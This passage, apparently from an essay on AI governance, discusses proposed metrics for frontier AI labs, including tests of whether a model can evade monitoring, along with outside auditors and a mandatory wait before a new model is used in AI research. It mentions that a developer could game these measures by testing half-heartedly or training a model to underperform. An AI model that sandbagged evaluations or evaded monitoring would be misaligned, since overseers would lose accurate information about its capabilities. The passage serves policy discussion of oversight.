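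Kaplan would track loss, a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Marlow could try to lower these numbers too, by testing half-heartedly or training a model to underperform. So the most important part of the reply may be Faisal's brief suggestion that outside auditors work inside the companies and check the figures on models nobody else can see. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one measure to another, which is a further argument for having someone else do the measuring.

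Faisal also describes a related proposal from Dario Amodei that a developer wait a set number of days before using a new frontier-advancing model in its own AI research. An auditor could check this fairly easily from the company's computer logs, and the developer couldn't shorten the wait by changing how it trains the model. To avoid the wait, Marlow's lawyers would first have to argue that its new model didn't advance the frontier.
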